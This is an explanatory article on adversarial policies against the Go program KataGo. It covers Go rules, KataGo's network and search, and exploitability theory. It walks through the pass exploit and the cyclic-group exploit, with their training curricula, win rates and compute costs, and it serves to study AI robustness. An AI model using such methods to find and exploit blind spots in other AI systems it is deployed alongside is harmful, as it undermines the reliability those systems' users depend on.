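# The cyclic-group exploit against superhuman Go programs and the limits of expert foresight

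## How Go is played and how KataGo chooses its moves

The cyclic-group exploit is a way of beating KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, by luring it into building a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo plays far better than any human, yet the program that first carried out the exploit loses to most amateurs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes how that program was trained solely to beat KataGo.

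### The rules

Go is a two-player game on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which cross at 361 points. Black moves first, and the players take turns placing one stone of their colour on an empty point. Stones never move, but the opponent can remove them by capturing them. Each player tries to finish with more of the board than the other, mainly by surrounding empty regions.

Capture depends on liberties, which are the empty points next to a stone along the board's lines, not diagonally. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a connected group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills the last one, they capture the whole group, whatever its size, and remove it from the board. The British Go Association's *How to Play* uses "string" for stones in solid contact and "group" for several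 strings that stand close together, but players commonly use "group" for both.

An empty space enclosed by a group is an eye, and it gives the group a liberty on the inside. Most rules forbid a move that leaves the player's own stone without liberties, unless the move captures something. The opponent can therefore capture a group with one single-point eye by filling every outside liberty first and then playing into the eye, which is now legal because it takes the group's last liberty. A group with two eyes is alive, meaning it can never be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes at the same time. A group that cannot make two eyes and cannot escape is dead, and players usually leave it on the board because both can tell that it would be captured.

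The hard cases arise when two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes. The players then race to fill each other's liberties. In the simplest kind of race, a group with seven liberties beats one with five, whoever moves first, and a player who miscounts by one or two can lose a quarter of the board. Sometimes neither side can make the next move without losing its own group, so both groups stay on the board, which players call seki.

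A ko is a position in which the players could capture and recapture single stones forever. Black captures a stone, and if White then captured the capturing stone, the board would be back where it was. The rules forbid this immediate recapture. White must first play elsewhere, ideally making a threat so large that Black has to answer it, and may then retake.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Japan and Korea use territory scoring, in which players count the empty points they have surrounded plus the stones they have captured. In the British Go Association's small example game, Black has 15 points of territory and one captured stone, White has 17 points of territory, and White wins by one. China uses area scoring, which counts a player's stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. The two methods nearly always give the same winner.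 White also receives a bonus, called komi, for moving second, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points.

Human players decide which stones are dead by discussing it. Computers need stricter rules, and most use the ten that Tromp and Taylor set out in *The game of Go*. A player's score is the number of points their stones occupy plus the number of empty points that connect only to their colour. A dead stone counts as living unless both players agree to remove it, so a single one left inside a large enemy area can make the empty points around it count for neither player. A player who is winning by any human assessment can therefore lose by passing before the dead stones are removed, and the first attack on KataGo exploited this.

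KataGo trained on variants of these rules, and Wang and colleagues ran their matches under one of them. Under that variant, the program removes enemy stones from any "pass-alive" area before counting the score. An area is pass-alive if its owner could pass on every turn from then on and still not lose the surrounding stones. Under the self-play settings on KataGo's rules page, the game also ends as soon as every point on the board is safe in this sense.

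When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with up to nine handicap stones already on the board. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. One rank is worth roughly one stone, so a 3 dan gives a 2 kyu four stones. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan, with much smaller steps between ranks. Wang and colleagues believe that a professional given nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine.

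### The network and the search

David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, released KataGo in 2019. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a design close to that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. KataGo combines a neural network, which evaluates a position without looking ahead, with a search through possible future moves.

The network takes in 18 yes-or-no facts about each point of the board. They include whether a stone of either colour is there, whether that stone has one, two or three liberties, whether any of the last five moves was played there, and whether a group could be captured in a ladder, a chase in which every move threatens capture and the defender never escapes. The input doesn't count liberties above three, so the network has to work out higher counts from the pattern of stones. It processes the board through layers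 of small filters, each of which combines a point with its immediate neighbours, so information about distant stones spreads layer by layer. Because that reach is limited, Wu added "global pooling", which feeds averages and maxima over the whole board back into the local filters. In a shorter test run, the network needed about 1.6 times as much training to become equally strong without global pooling.

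The network's two most important outputs are the policy and the value. The policy gives every legal move, including the pass, a probability according to how likely it is to be good. The value estimates the chance that the player to move will win. The network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point at the end. Wu added these extra predictions to speed up learning, because it is hard to tell from a loss alone which part of the board the network misjudged, and an ownership map shows this directly.

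KataGo can play straight from the policy, and that is what "without search" means. Normally it runs a Monte Carlo tree search first. The search starts from the current position and builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. On each pass, or playout, it walks down the tree from the top, and at every branching it picks the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(c)}$$

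Here $V(c)$ is the average value of all positions examined so far beyond that move, $P(c)$ is the probability the policy assigns to it, $N(c)$ is the number of playouts that have already gone through it, and $N$ is the total number of playouts for all moves from the same position. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions so far. The second favours moves with a high policy probability and few playouts, and it shrinks as a move accumulates playouts. When a playout reaches a position that isn't in the tree, KataGo adds the position, evaluates it with the network and updates the averages for the moves that led to it. After examining a set number of positions, called visits, KataGo generally plays the move with the most visits.

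The search corrects many of the network's errors, but it relies on the network both to evaluate positions and to choose which moves to examine. Suppose the policy gives the only saving move a probability of one in a thousand. With the constants in Wu's paper, an untried move can start with a value 0.2 below that of the position, and the second term makes up that difference only after about 33,000 playouts, while Wu's test matches allowed 1,600 per move.

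### Training by self-play

KataGo learned without human games. It started from random play and played against itself, using search to choose its moves. Training then shifted the policy towards the moves on which the search had spent its playouts, and the value estimate towards the actual result of the game. Since the search usually plays better than the raw policy that guides it, each round yields a slightly better network, which then guides a better search. To keep self-play from settling on a narrow range of moves too early, KataGo mixed random noise into the policy at the root of the search tree, giving the noise a quarter of the total weight. Each new network was tested only against the current one, and replaced it only if it won at least 100 of 200 games.

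The main run in Wu's paper lasted 19 days on at most 28 V100 graphics chips and produced 4.2 million games. The resulting network beat ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, in 239 of 400 games, using about a fiftieth of the computation. Training continued long afterward, later on machines supplied by volunteers. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest established network at the time of the attack had taken about 57 million games and at least 15,881 GPU-days to train, a GPU-day being one day of work by a single V100. The volunteer run is still going. In September 2026 KataGo's training site reported good progress with transformers, a different type of network from the ones the attackers faced in 2022.

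### How strong KataGo is

Go researchers measure strength in Elo points. A player who is $D$ points ahead should win a share $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$ of the games, or 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for 400. To place the 2022 network on the human scale, Wang and colleagues started with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30 while searching 80,000 visits a move. They took this to mean a lead of at least 400 points over the best human, who was rated 3,845 at the time. They then linked ELF to the 2022 network through ELF's later improvement and the 2019 KataGo network. Playing without search, the 2022 network won 27 of 3,200 games against the 2019 network with 1,600 visits.

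Without search, KataGo's network has an estimated rating of about 2,738 points, the level of a weak professional. With 8 visits, the estimate rises to 3,063, which would place it in the world's top 500. KataGo is estimated to be superhuman beyond 128 visits and to reach about 4,500 points at 512 visits, more than 600 above the top-ranked human. With that gap, the human should win two or three games in a hundred.

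These numbers are uncertain. Twenty wins out of twenty are statistically compatible with a true win rate of 83%, below the 90% the anchor requires. The same paper also calls the searchless network "competitive with top professionals" in one place and comparable to a top-100 European player in another, which are quite different standards. There is no serious doubt that KataGo with a normal amount of search outplays every human in even games. The size of its lead may be less certain than four-digit ratings suggest, since Shin Jin-seo, the leading South Korean professional, won two out of three games against it in 2026 with a handicap of only two stones.

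A more basic limitation is that every link in the chain assumes that a program that beats the players who beat everyone else will beat everyone else too. A rating is also an average over the opponents a program has met. In a 2019 post on Jane Street's blog, KataGo's developer called the Go programs of the day superhuman "on average", qualifying the claim because they still misread some large fights and unusual shapes.

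### Exploitability

In game theory, the exploitability of a strategy is the amount by which its result against the most damaging possible opponent falls short of what perfect play would secure. For a strategy $\pi$, it equals $v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$, where $v^*$ is the result under perfect play by both sides, $b(\pi)$ is the most damaging opponent, called the best response, and $v(\pi, b(\pi))$ is the result when the two meet. Exploitability is zero only if no opponent can do better against the strategy than against perfect play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is just as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Nobody can compute exploitability for Go, which has around $10^{170}$ decision points, because finding the best response means going through the whole game tree.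 Researchers can instead freeze the program and train an opponent against it. The opponent's success shows that the program is at least that exploitable, and the amount of training it needed gives some idea of how hard the weakness was to find.

### Why self-play might have removed the weaknesses

Wang and colleagues assume that any program for a game as complex as Go, including KataGo, must have weak spots. They wanted to know whether an attacker could find one with reasonable effort, and there were decent reasons to expect that an attacker could not.

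KataGo trained by playing against copies of itself, so throughout training it faced an opponent that played to win and improved at the same pace. If a simple trick worked, self-play should eventually have turned it up, and KataGo would then have learned to counter it. Image classifiers usually train on pictures that nobody chose in order to fool them, though engineers can make them somewhat more robust by adding deliberately misleading ones. KataGo also looks ahead, so a trick has to work against its search as well as its network. Wang and colleagues picked KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

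There is also a mathematical argument for self-play. In the idealised form that George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the other's past play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Such strategies have zero exploitability. KataGo's training only resembles this process, because it learns approximate replies to its recent self rather than exact best replies to the average of its whole history. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that replies only to its latest strategy can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor each time without becoming any harder to exploit.

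So it matters whether Go, as strong programs play it, contains loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A game is transitive if A beating B and B beating C guarantees that A beats C. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people enjoy have many loops at middling levels of skill and almost none at the highest levels, as the outcome comes to depend less on style and more on strength. A diagram of such a game, with skill as the height and the amount of looping as the width, looks like a spinning top.

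The researchers proved that Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each of which beats the one before it, with the first beating the last. In their construction, each player spends the opening signalling an identity number by where it places stones on its own half of the board, then wins or loses on purpose according to a table fixed in advance. No sensible player would play this way, and the strategies are weak. The evidence for the claim about the top of the scale was experimental. In each of several games, the researchers pitted about 1,000 simple search programs of varying depth against one another, sorted them into layers of similar strength, and used the number of programs in a layer to measure looping. The middle layers were the largest, as predicted.

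For Go, however, they ran this on a 3×3 board, which has nine points and no room for the large fights that decide a real game. Even there, the strongest layer held more than one style of play. Czarnecki and colleagues also noted that self-play with a single strategy is sure to keep improving only in a fully transitive game. They warned that loops may hurt learning algorithms more than they hurt people, citing exploits that human players had found in OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2. Given these caveats, the paper makes it only plausible that a program of KataGo's strength would be hard to catch in a loop.

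Red-teaming, a term from military exercises and computer security, means deliberately searching a system for failures before others find them. The search can be done by people with ideas about where the system is weak, or by a program trained to find the weakness. Wang and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo. They wanted an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats, because a program that won by playing better Go or searching deeper would have taught them nothing about KataGo's weaknesses.

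## An attack that makes KataGo pass too early

The first attack that beat KataGo got it to pass, and so end the game, when it was behind under the rules in use. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, November 2022) described this attack. The paper is an early version of the one from 2023, and its training method later produced the separate cyclic exploit.

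### Earlier adversarial policies

An adversarial policy is a strategy that a program learns solely to beat one particular opponent. Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies* (2020), with simulated robots as victims. Most earlier attacks on such programs had tampered with what the victim observed, which a real attacker often cannot do. Gleave's adversaries took part only as the other player, and they could often win just by causing small changes in the victim's actions. The victims had trained by self-play but were still well below human skill, so more training might have removed the weakness.

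Timbers and colleagues tested a stronger victim, a replica of AlphaZero. In the 2022 version of *Approximate Exploitability*, their adversary beat it in 90% of games when it played without search, and in 65% when it used 800 visits a move. The replica's strength is hard to judge because it is proprietary and has never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues first concluded that it must be much weaker than the real AlphaZero, but changed their minds after Timbers and colleagues told them that it ran on the original code and matched the original training runs. Their later estimates range from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman, depending on which older program they compare it with. If the higher estimates are right, the attack on KataGo was less of a first than the abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper suggests. They don't present their method as a conceptual breakthrough, but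 unlike with the replica, anyone could download KataGo and check its strength.

The idea of attacking KataGo came from a position that Dennis, who was also on the Go team, had built by hand. Black's stones stand in separate columns, and Black wins by connecting them and then capturing a large white group. This takes no skill, because whenever White plays into a gap between two columns, Black can connect them by answering in the same gap. Yet when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 48% of the games and won another 18% by only half a point. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because it has to answer correctly every time over a long stretch of play. However, the position looks nothing like a real game, and an attacker who starts from an empty board has to steer KataGo into trouble using only legal moves.

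### How the adversary trains

The attacker has a copy of the victim and can feed any position into its network and read the output, but can't see the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who can run a commercial or open-source Go program has at least this much access. The victim's weights stay fixed, so it doesn't learn from its defeats. During a game, the attacker can only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

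Wang and colleagues started from KataGo's training code and replaced self-play with what they call victim-play, in which the adversary plays every game against a frozen victim. The adversary learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to exploit the victim rather than imitate it.

The search also had to change. In self-play, KataGo can predict its opponent's moves with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary plays against a different network, so on the victim's turns in the search tree, it samples a reply from the victim's policy. On its own turns, it selects moves much as KataGo does. A move that sets an obvious trap can therefore get a high value if this victim tends to fall into it.

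This prediction is accurate for a victim that plays straight from its policy, but it underestimates a victim that searches. Wang and colleagues therefore built a second version, which runs the victim's entire search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. Doing so multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so they used this version mainly to test how much an accurate model of the victim would help.

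The adversary's network started with random weights. Starting from a copy of KataGo would have required access to its weights, and Wang and colleagues also hoped that a random start would lead to odd weaknesses rather than to ordinary good play. The network was small, with 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels, compared with 40 blocks and 256 channels in the final victim. A random network loses nearly every game against a strong opponent, which gives it little to learn from. KataGo's additional training targets, such as who ends up owning each point, helped because even a lost game contains information about them.

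It also helped to train the adversary on a curriculum of successively later versions of KataGo. KataGo's developers have published snapshots of the network from throughout its training. The adversary started against a snapshot from about a quarter of the way through and moved on to a later one whenever it was winning more than half its games. The curriculum had six snapshots, ending with the strongest established network.

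Wang and colleagues judged the attack by how much compute it took to train as well as by its win rate, to rule out the possibility that the adversary won only because it had trained for longer than KataGo.

### How the pass exploit works

The best adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest network playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It also specialised heavily, and late in training its win rate against the first and weakest snapshot in the curriculum fell from above 90% to about 22%.

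In a typical game, the adversary walls off a corner and scatters a few weak stones across the rest of the board, which it otherwise leaves to KataGo. A simplified position shows why KataGo then loses if it passes. The adversary plays Black and has placed 50 stones, while KataGo plays White and has placed 49. Forty of the black stones enclose 80 empty points in a corner with no white stone in it. The other ten lie in White's area, where each of the 182 empty points connects to at least one of them. It is White's turn, and White could easily capture all ten.

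| What White does | Black's score | White's score, with 6.5 komi | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, and Black passes too | 130 | 55.5 | Black wins by 74.5 |
| Captures the ten stones before passing | 120 | 247.5 | White wins by 127.5 |
| Puts one stone in Black's corner, and both then pass | 50 | 56.5 | White wins by 6.5 |

If both players pass immediately, Black gets 50 points for stones and 80 for the corner. White gets nothing for the 182 empty points, because they touch black stones as well as white ones. The last row of the table follows from the same rule. Even a single hopeless white stone in the corner would cancel Black's territory there, as Gleave explained in xutw21's Reddit thread about the paper.

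In a sample of 250 real games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and it won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. Its score predictions were typically off by more than 220 points, while those of the adversary's much smaller network were off by about two, so a network can evidently learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network hadn't learned to do so because such positions hardly ever came up in self-play.

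The adversary plays Go very badly. One of the researchers, a novice weaker than 20 kyu, played it once with each colour and won both games overwhelmingly. The adversary was at a slight disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the human's replies, but a person who knows not to pass early is unlikely to lose to this strategy.

The strategy looks easy to copy, and the same novice tried it against KataGo. The novice failed under the settings used in the experiments, but won by 18.5 points against NeuralZ06, a KataGo bot that played without search and was ranked 8 dan on the KGS Go server. However, NeuralZ06 ran with an option turned on that makes KataGo pass more readily, as a courtesy to human opponents.

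Wang and colleagues also tried fixed scripts. One that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo took Black and didn't search, mostly because of the komi. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points, so it had probably learned something subtler than the general plan. Without search, the earliest KataGo snapshot in the curriculum lost every game to a script that placed stones at random anywhere on the board and passed once passing would win.

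### How much search stops it

The attack becomes much less effective as KataGo searches more. With 8 visits a move, KataGo lost only 15.3% of games to the standard adversary. An adversary that simulates KataGo's search still won 87.8% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16. FAR AI's project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, puts the attack's limit at around 8 visits, where KataGo plays well below superhuman level.

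The first version of the paper claimed much more. It reported that the standard adversary won 80% of games against KataGo at 32 visits. When the adversary itself searched 4,096 visits a move, it won 54% against 64 visits, a level the abstract called "near-superhuman". In an abstract for a reinforcement learning workshop, Wang and colleagues reported more than 80% at a "near-superhuman" amount of search. David Wu, KataGo's developer, could not reproduce this. According to a comment in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a LessWrong discussion, Wu found that the network alone was vulnerable but that even a tiny search stopped the losing passes. He thought a bug in the code for running matches was a plausible explanation. The revised paper reports no success for the pass exploit from 32 visits upwards, which is much closer to what Wu found, so the original claim about near-superhuman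 play should be set aside for this attack.

### The dispute over the scoring rules

Several Go players objected that KataGo had not really lost. Two people finishing such a game would agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them and give KataGo an enormous win. On this view, the attack exploits a technicality of computer scoring and KataGo's pass was correct. One commenter on LessWrong gave KataGo credit for playing the way its human users would want.

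Gleave replied on Reddit that the team had left KataGo's scoring code unchanged. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and the team had set that input to the rules of the match. KataGo had played more of its training games under those rules than under any others. Wu's own paper also used Tromp-Taylor rules to compare KataGo with other programs.

Much of the argument was about the one exception in these rules, under which the program removes dead stones from pass-alive areas before counting. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player, wrote on Reddit that this explained the exploit completely. He assumed that KataGo's territory was pass-alive, so that it would have won under its training rules. Gleave pointed out that the territory wasn't pass-alive, because if White in the published game passed on every turn, Black could eventually surround and capture the white stones around it.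 KataGo therefore had to remove the dead stones itself, in training as in the match. Pelrine then accepted that there was "something more than just an exploit against the rules", and he later joined the team as its Go expert. On LessWrong, a critic who had made the same mistake withdrew the objection.

With a few more visits and exactly the same rules, KataGo stops passing in these positions. This is better evidence than any reading of the rulebook that the early pass is a mistake, because looking further ahead would not have changed KataGo's move if it had been playing to win under different rules. Tony Wang made a similar point in a LessWrong reply quoted by Mind Matters (2022). He wrote that KataGo can recognise that passing loses, but with very little search it "does not have the foresight to avoid this".

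Wang considered the weakness a real failure of the network, because the network learns to imitate the results of search and should therefore pick up whatever the search discovers. A LessWrong commenter replied that positions like these might be too rare in training for the network to learn from them, and an average error of over 200 points suggests that they were. The commenter didn't consider this a serious fault, because the network isn't meant to solve every problem without search. Training it to spot such positions might also use up capacity that it needs for ordinary Go.

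Wu called the research good and interesting, but he objected to the phrase "near-superhuman". He wrote on Reddit that if 64 visits are barely enough for superhuman play in familiar positions, nobody should expect them to be enough in very unfamiliar ones. KataGo's self-play used about 1,500 visits a move at the time, and programs in serious competitions use millions. Gleave conceded that attacking the network alone does not test the full program, but noted that some bots on KGS play without search and still beat strong humans.

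A specialist in multi-agent systems, the study of several interacting decision-makers, made a different complaint on Twitter, saying that textbooks already explain why simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. The team replied that most of the machine-learning experts they consulted beforehand had expected the attack to fail, though this is the team's recollection and isn't backed by recorded forecasts. Both statements can be true, because the theory allowed for a weakness somewhere but didn't predict that one would involve passing or that 20 GPU-days would be enough to find it.

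### The patch and its side effect

Wu also wondered whether training KataGo on these positions would protect it broadly, or only until someone trained a slightly different adversary. Wang and colleagues instead changed the program by hand. According to FAR AI, they did this to keep later adversaries from getting stuck on the pass exploit.

After each search, the patch sets the probability of passing to zero unless KataGo has no legal moves left or its only legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. The patch identifies this territory with a function that KataGo already had. In practice, KataGo has to keep playing until its area is completely secure, and it captures the scattered stones in the process.

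The same adversary then lost all 1,600 of its games, even though KataGo was still playing without search. This also showed that the early pass had caused KataGo's earlier losses, since blocking it was enough to reverse almost certain defeat without changing the network or its mistaken evaluations.

The patch makes KataGo keep playing long after the result is clear, which is tiresome for human opponents, and it depends on Go knowledge that people wrote into the program. It also creates a new weakness, because passing is sometimes the only good move. In a seki, whoever moves first loses a group, so both players normally leave it alone and eventually pass. The patched KataGo can't pass while the groups' shared liberties remain open, because they are legal moves outside its pass-alive territory. It can play harmless moves elsewhere, but once these run out it has to play in the seki and lose a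 group that was safe, while its opponent is free to pass.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless repeated the training against the patched program, and this time the adversary learned the cyclic exploit.

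## An attack that captures a ring of stones

In the cyclic exploit, KataGo surrounds a small enemy group with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures all of it. Wang and colleagues gave the adversary no hint of this plan. The captured stones come off the board during play, as they would in a game between two people, so the complaint that KataGo had lost only on a scoring technicality doesn't apply here.

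### Training against the patched program

The training method and the small, randomly initialised network were the same as before, but the curriculum was much longer. It started with an early snapshot of KataGo whose network was no bigger than the adversary's, and continued through ten later ones, all playing without search. Wang and colleagues then raised the search of the last and strongest network in steps from 2 visits a move to 131,072. Once KataGo searched, the adversary had to win more than three quarters of its games, rather than half, to move on. Even against the 131,072-visit victim, the adversary predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's network alone, without modelling its search.

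An adversary trained against a patched program may learn to attack the patch. This happened in a separate run with an adversary that started from the weights of an early KataGo network. It kept setting up sekis, where the patched program has to play and lose its stones, and it lost to KataGo without the patch. Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary against the unpatched program to rule this out, and it did slightly better than against the patched one. Simple scripts don't explain the result either, since none worked well against patched KataGo, even when KataGo played without search. Only one script, which mirrored KataGo's moves across the diagonal, won now and then.

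### One game, from the bait to the capture

Kellin Pelrine, a 6 dan player, annotated a game that shows the usual pattern. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the patch on. According to *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, the adversary was from shortly before the end of training, and the game lasted 298 moves.

The adversary opens with odd, inferior moves. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human playing black would have a large advantage.

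On move 20, the adversary starts building a small group in one quarter of the board as bait. The group has room inside for only a two-by-two block of points, a shape players call a square four. This is too compact to divide into two eyes, so by normal standards the group is dead. Everywhere else, the adversary plays close to the edge, mostly on the second and third lines, and leaves the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps later, because KataGo is already so strong in the centre that it tends to leave moves there unanswered, which gives the adversary the free moves it needs to build its outer wall.

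From move 74, the adversary uses its dead stones to begin an encirclement. KataGo's stones around the bait form a group that loops round and connects to itself, and over the next hundred moves or so the adversary closes in on this ring from outside. The ring could survive being surrounded if it had two eyes, but the bait takes up the space inside it. KataGo therefore has to connect the ring to other black stones, or capture some of the white ones, before the ring runs out of liberties.

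Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with any of several straightforward moves. Pelrine thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere until the ring could no longer escape, and the adversary won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple defence that works against later versions of the attack. The player with the ring captures the group inside it before the ring is in danger. The inner group has few liberties and cannot gain more, so an amateur can do this almost every time.

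In most games that the adversary wins, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In a game at 4,096 visits, which Wang and colleagues picked at random, the estimate swung back and forth before the capture. According to *Game analysis*, it was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the group. A ko fight was under way at the time, and presumably the search found the capture on some turns and missed it on others. The adversary's estimate changed much more slowly.

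### How often the attack wins

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, searching 600 visits a move, against KataGo with and without the patch.

| KataGo | Visits a move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
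| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is far stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, so these results, unlike the pass exploit, don't depend on weakening it. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many visits when it beat four top professionals.

The rates in the last two rows are less precise than the others. With 50 games, a measured rate of 72% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%, so the drop between one million and ten million visits could be chance. The drop from 97% is too large to be chance. At ten million visits, KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel so that the games would finish in a reasonable time. For a given number of visits, more threads tend to make it weaker, so KataGo might have done somewhat better with ten million visits on a single thread.

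The adversary wins without looking further ahead than KataGo. At ten million visits, KataGo examined more than 16,000 positions for each one the adversary examined. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and searching more didn't help.

The scores are lopsided because the adversary either captures a huge group or has given away most of the board without making that capture. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's website, has eight sample games played at ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

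Pelrine also went through ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In all ten, KataGo had formed a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In six, it then broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may have recognised the threat, but these are also ordinary moves for a player tidying up a won game. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn with correct play, but didn't. This was partly because it assumes that KataGo doesn't search, so it has no reason to capture immediately if it predicts that KataGo will overlook the danger for another turn.

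The same flaw made the adversary lose some of its games against KataGo at one million visits. It lost 9 of 50, and Pelrine found that it had held a winning position in five of those. Wang and colleagues returned to the last winning position in each of the five games and let the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search. It found the right move in two of the positions when it simulated 10 visits, and in all five by the time it simulated 100,000. If it had won those five games, it would have won 46 of the 50, so the 82% in the table understates how exploitable KataGo was.

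### What the attack cost

Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single V100 chip, roughly 109 times as much computation as the pass exploit. The adversary played 1.01 million games, fewer than 2% as many as KataGo had played in its own training. Its computation was a much larger fraction of KataGo's, because the computation per game rises in proportion to the victim's visits, and the last stages of the curriculum used victims that searched very deeply.

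The attack was effective well before training ended. After 750 GPU-days, the adversary won 64.6% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 it won 94%. The curriculum then moved on to deeper searches, and another 1,017 GPU-days raised the win rate at 4,096 visits by less than two percentage points.

Wang and colleagues put the attack's total computation at 14% of that used to train KataGo, while Tseng and colleagues put it at 10%. Both papers report the same amount of computation for the attack, but Tseng and colleagues, in the later paper, estimate that KataGo's training took 21,681 GPU-days instead of 15,881. KataGo's developers had documented the first 6,730 GPU-days, which produced 1.23 billion rows of training data. Volunteers' machines then produced another 1.67 billion rows, and nobody had directly recorded how much computation those took.

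The first estimate assumed that each row of the volunteers' data took as much compute as the average row of the developers' data. Wang and colleagues presented the result as a lower bound because the developers' average included early weeks with small networks that needed less compute, and because the volunteers' machines searched more for each move. Their 14% is therefore closer to an upper bound on the attack's share.

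Tseng and colleagues corrected for both problems. They took the cost per row from only the last 118.5 days of the developers' run, when the networks were about as expensive as the later ones. In that period, 5,451 GPU-days had produced 761 million rows. They then added a quarter for the extra search, which had gone up from 1,000 visits to 1,500 in the full searches. With rounded figures, this gives

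$$6{,}730 + 1{,}669 \text{ million} \times 1.25 \times \frac{5{,}451}{761 \text{ million}} \approx 21{,}700$$

The added quarter is a crude guess, as they acknowledge, but the correction is almost certainly in the right direction. By the revised figure, the version of the adversary that won 94% of its games was trained with less than 6% of the compute used to train KataGo.

### From small traps to rings

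The adversary didn't use rings at first. To trace how its strategy developed, the team's Go expert examined five random games against each of four victims at roughly every tenth of the adversary's training. The victims were a very early KataGo snapshot, one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the final network with and without search. For each game the adversary won, the expert counted the moves between the victim's last chance to save its stones and their capture. This number, which Wang and colleagues call the moves-to-capture, measures how far ahead the victim would have had to look.

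Early in training, the adversary regularly beat only the weakest KataGo snapshot. The expert found no consistent plan in these games. KataGo's early networks seemed to miscount liberties in many kinds of positions, and the captures followed almost immediately.

By about 220 million of its eventual 545 million training steps, the adversary had developed a strategy. It let KataGo build a very large group with few liberties and surrounded it with kos and with single stones in atari, meaning stones that KataGo could have captured on its next move. KataGo often filled one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group, and the adversary then captured everything. The targeted group was sometimes a ring, but usually not. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training up to about this point took only 164 GPU-days. The strategy consistently beat KataGo's network, but it almost never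 beat KataGo at 4,096 visits, because KataGo could save its group until the end and a search of that size would usually detect the threat.

Meanwhile the adversary began to lose to the weakest snapshot, which it had beaten earlier. This snapshot played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, including captures that gained little, and some of these happened to save the big group. The expert didn't think it judged the positions any better than the later networks did. Human beginners often play such moves too, because they can't tell whether a defence is necessary. KataGo's later training had removed this habit and the accidental protection it gave, presumably because unnecessary defensive moves waste points in an ordinary game.

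From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings. Until nearly 500 million steps, it still struggled against victims that used search. Successful attacks on KataGo at 4,096 visits seem to need a moves-to-capture of at least three. Many of the adversary's traps were still shorter than that, often because of the kos and loose stones it had carried over from its previous strategy. Towards the end of the run, it began to produce rings that were lost many moves before their capture, and its win rate against deeper searches rose sharply. If Wang and colleagues had stopped the run at 400 million steps, they would probably have concluded that a few thousand visits were enough to protect KataGo.

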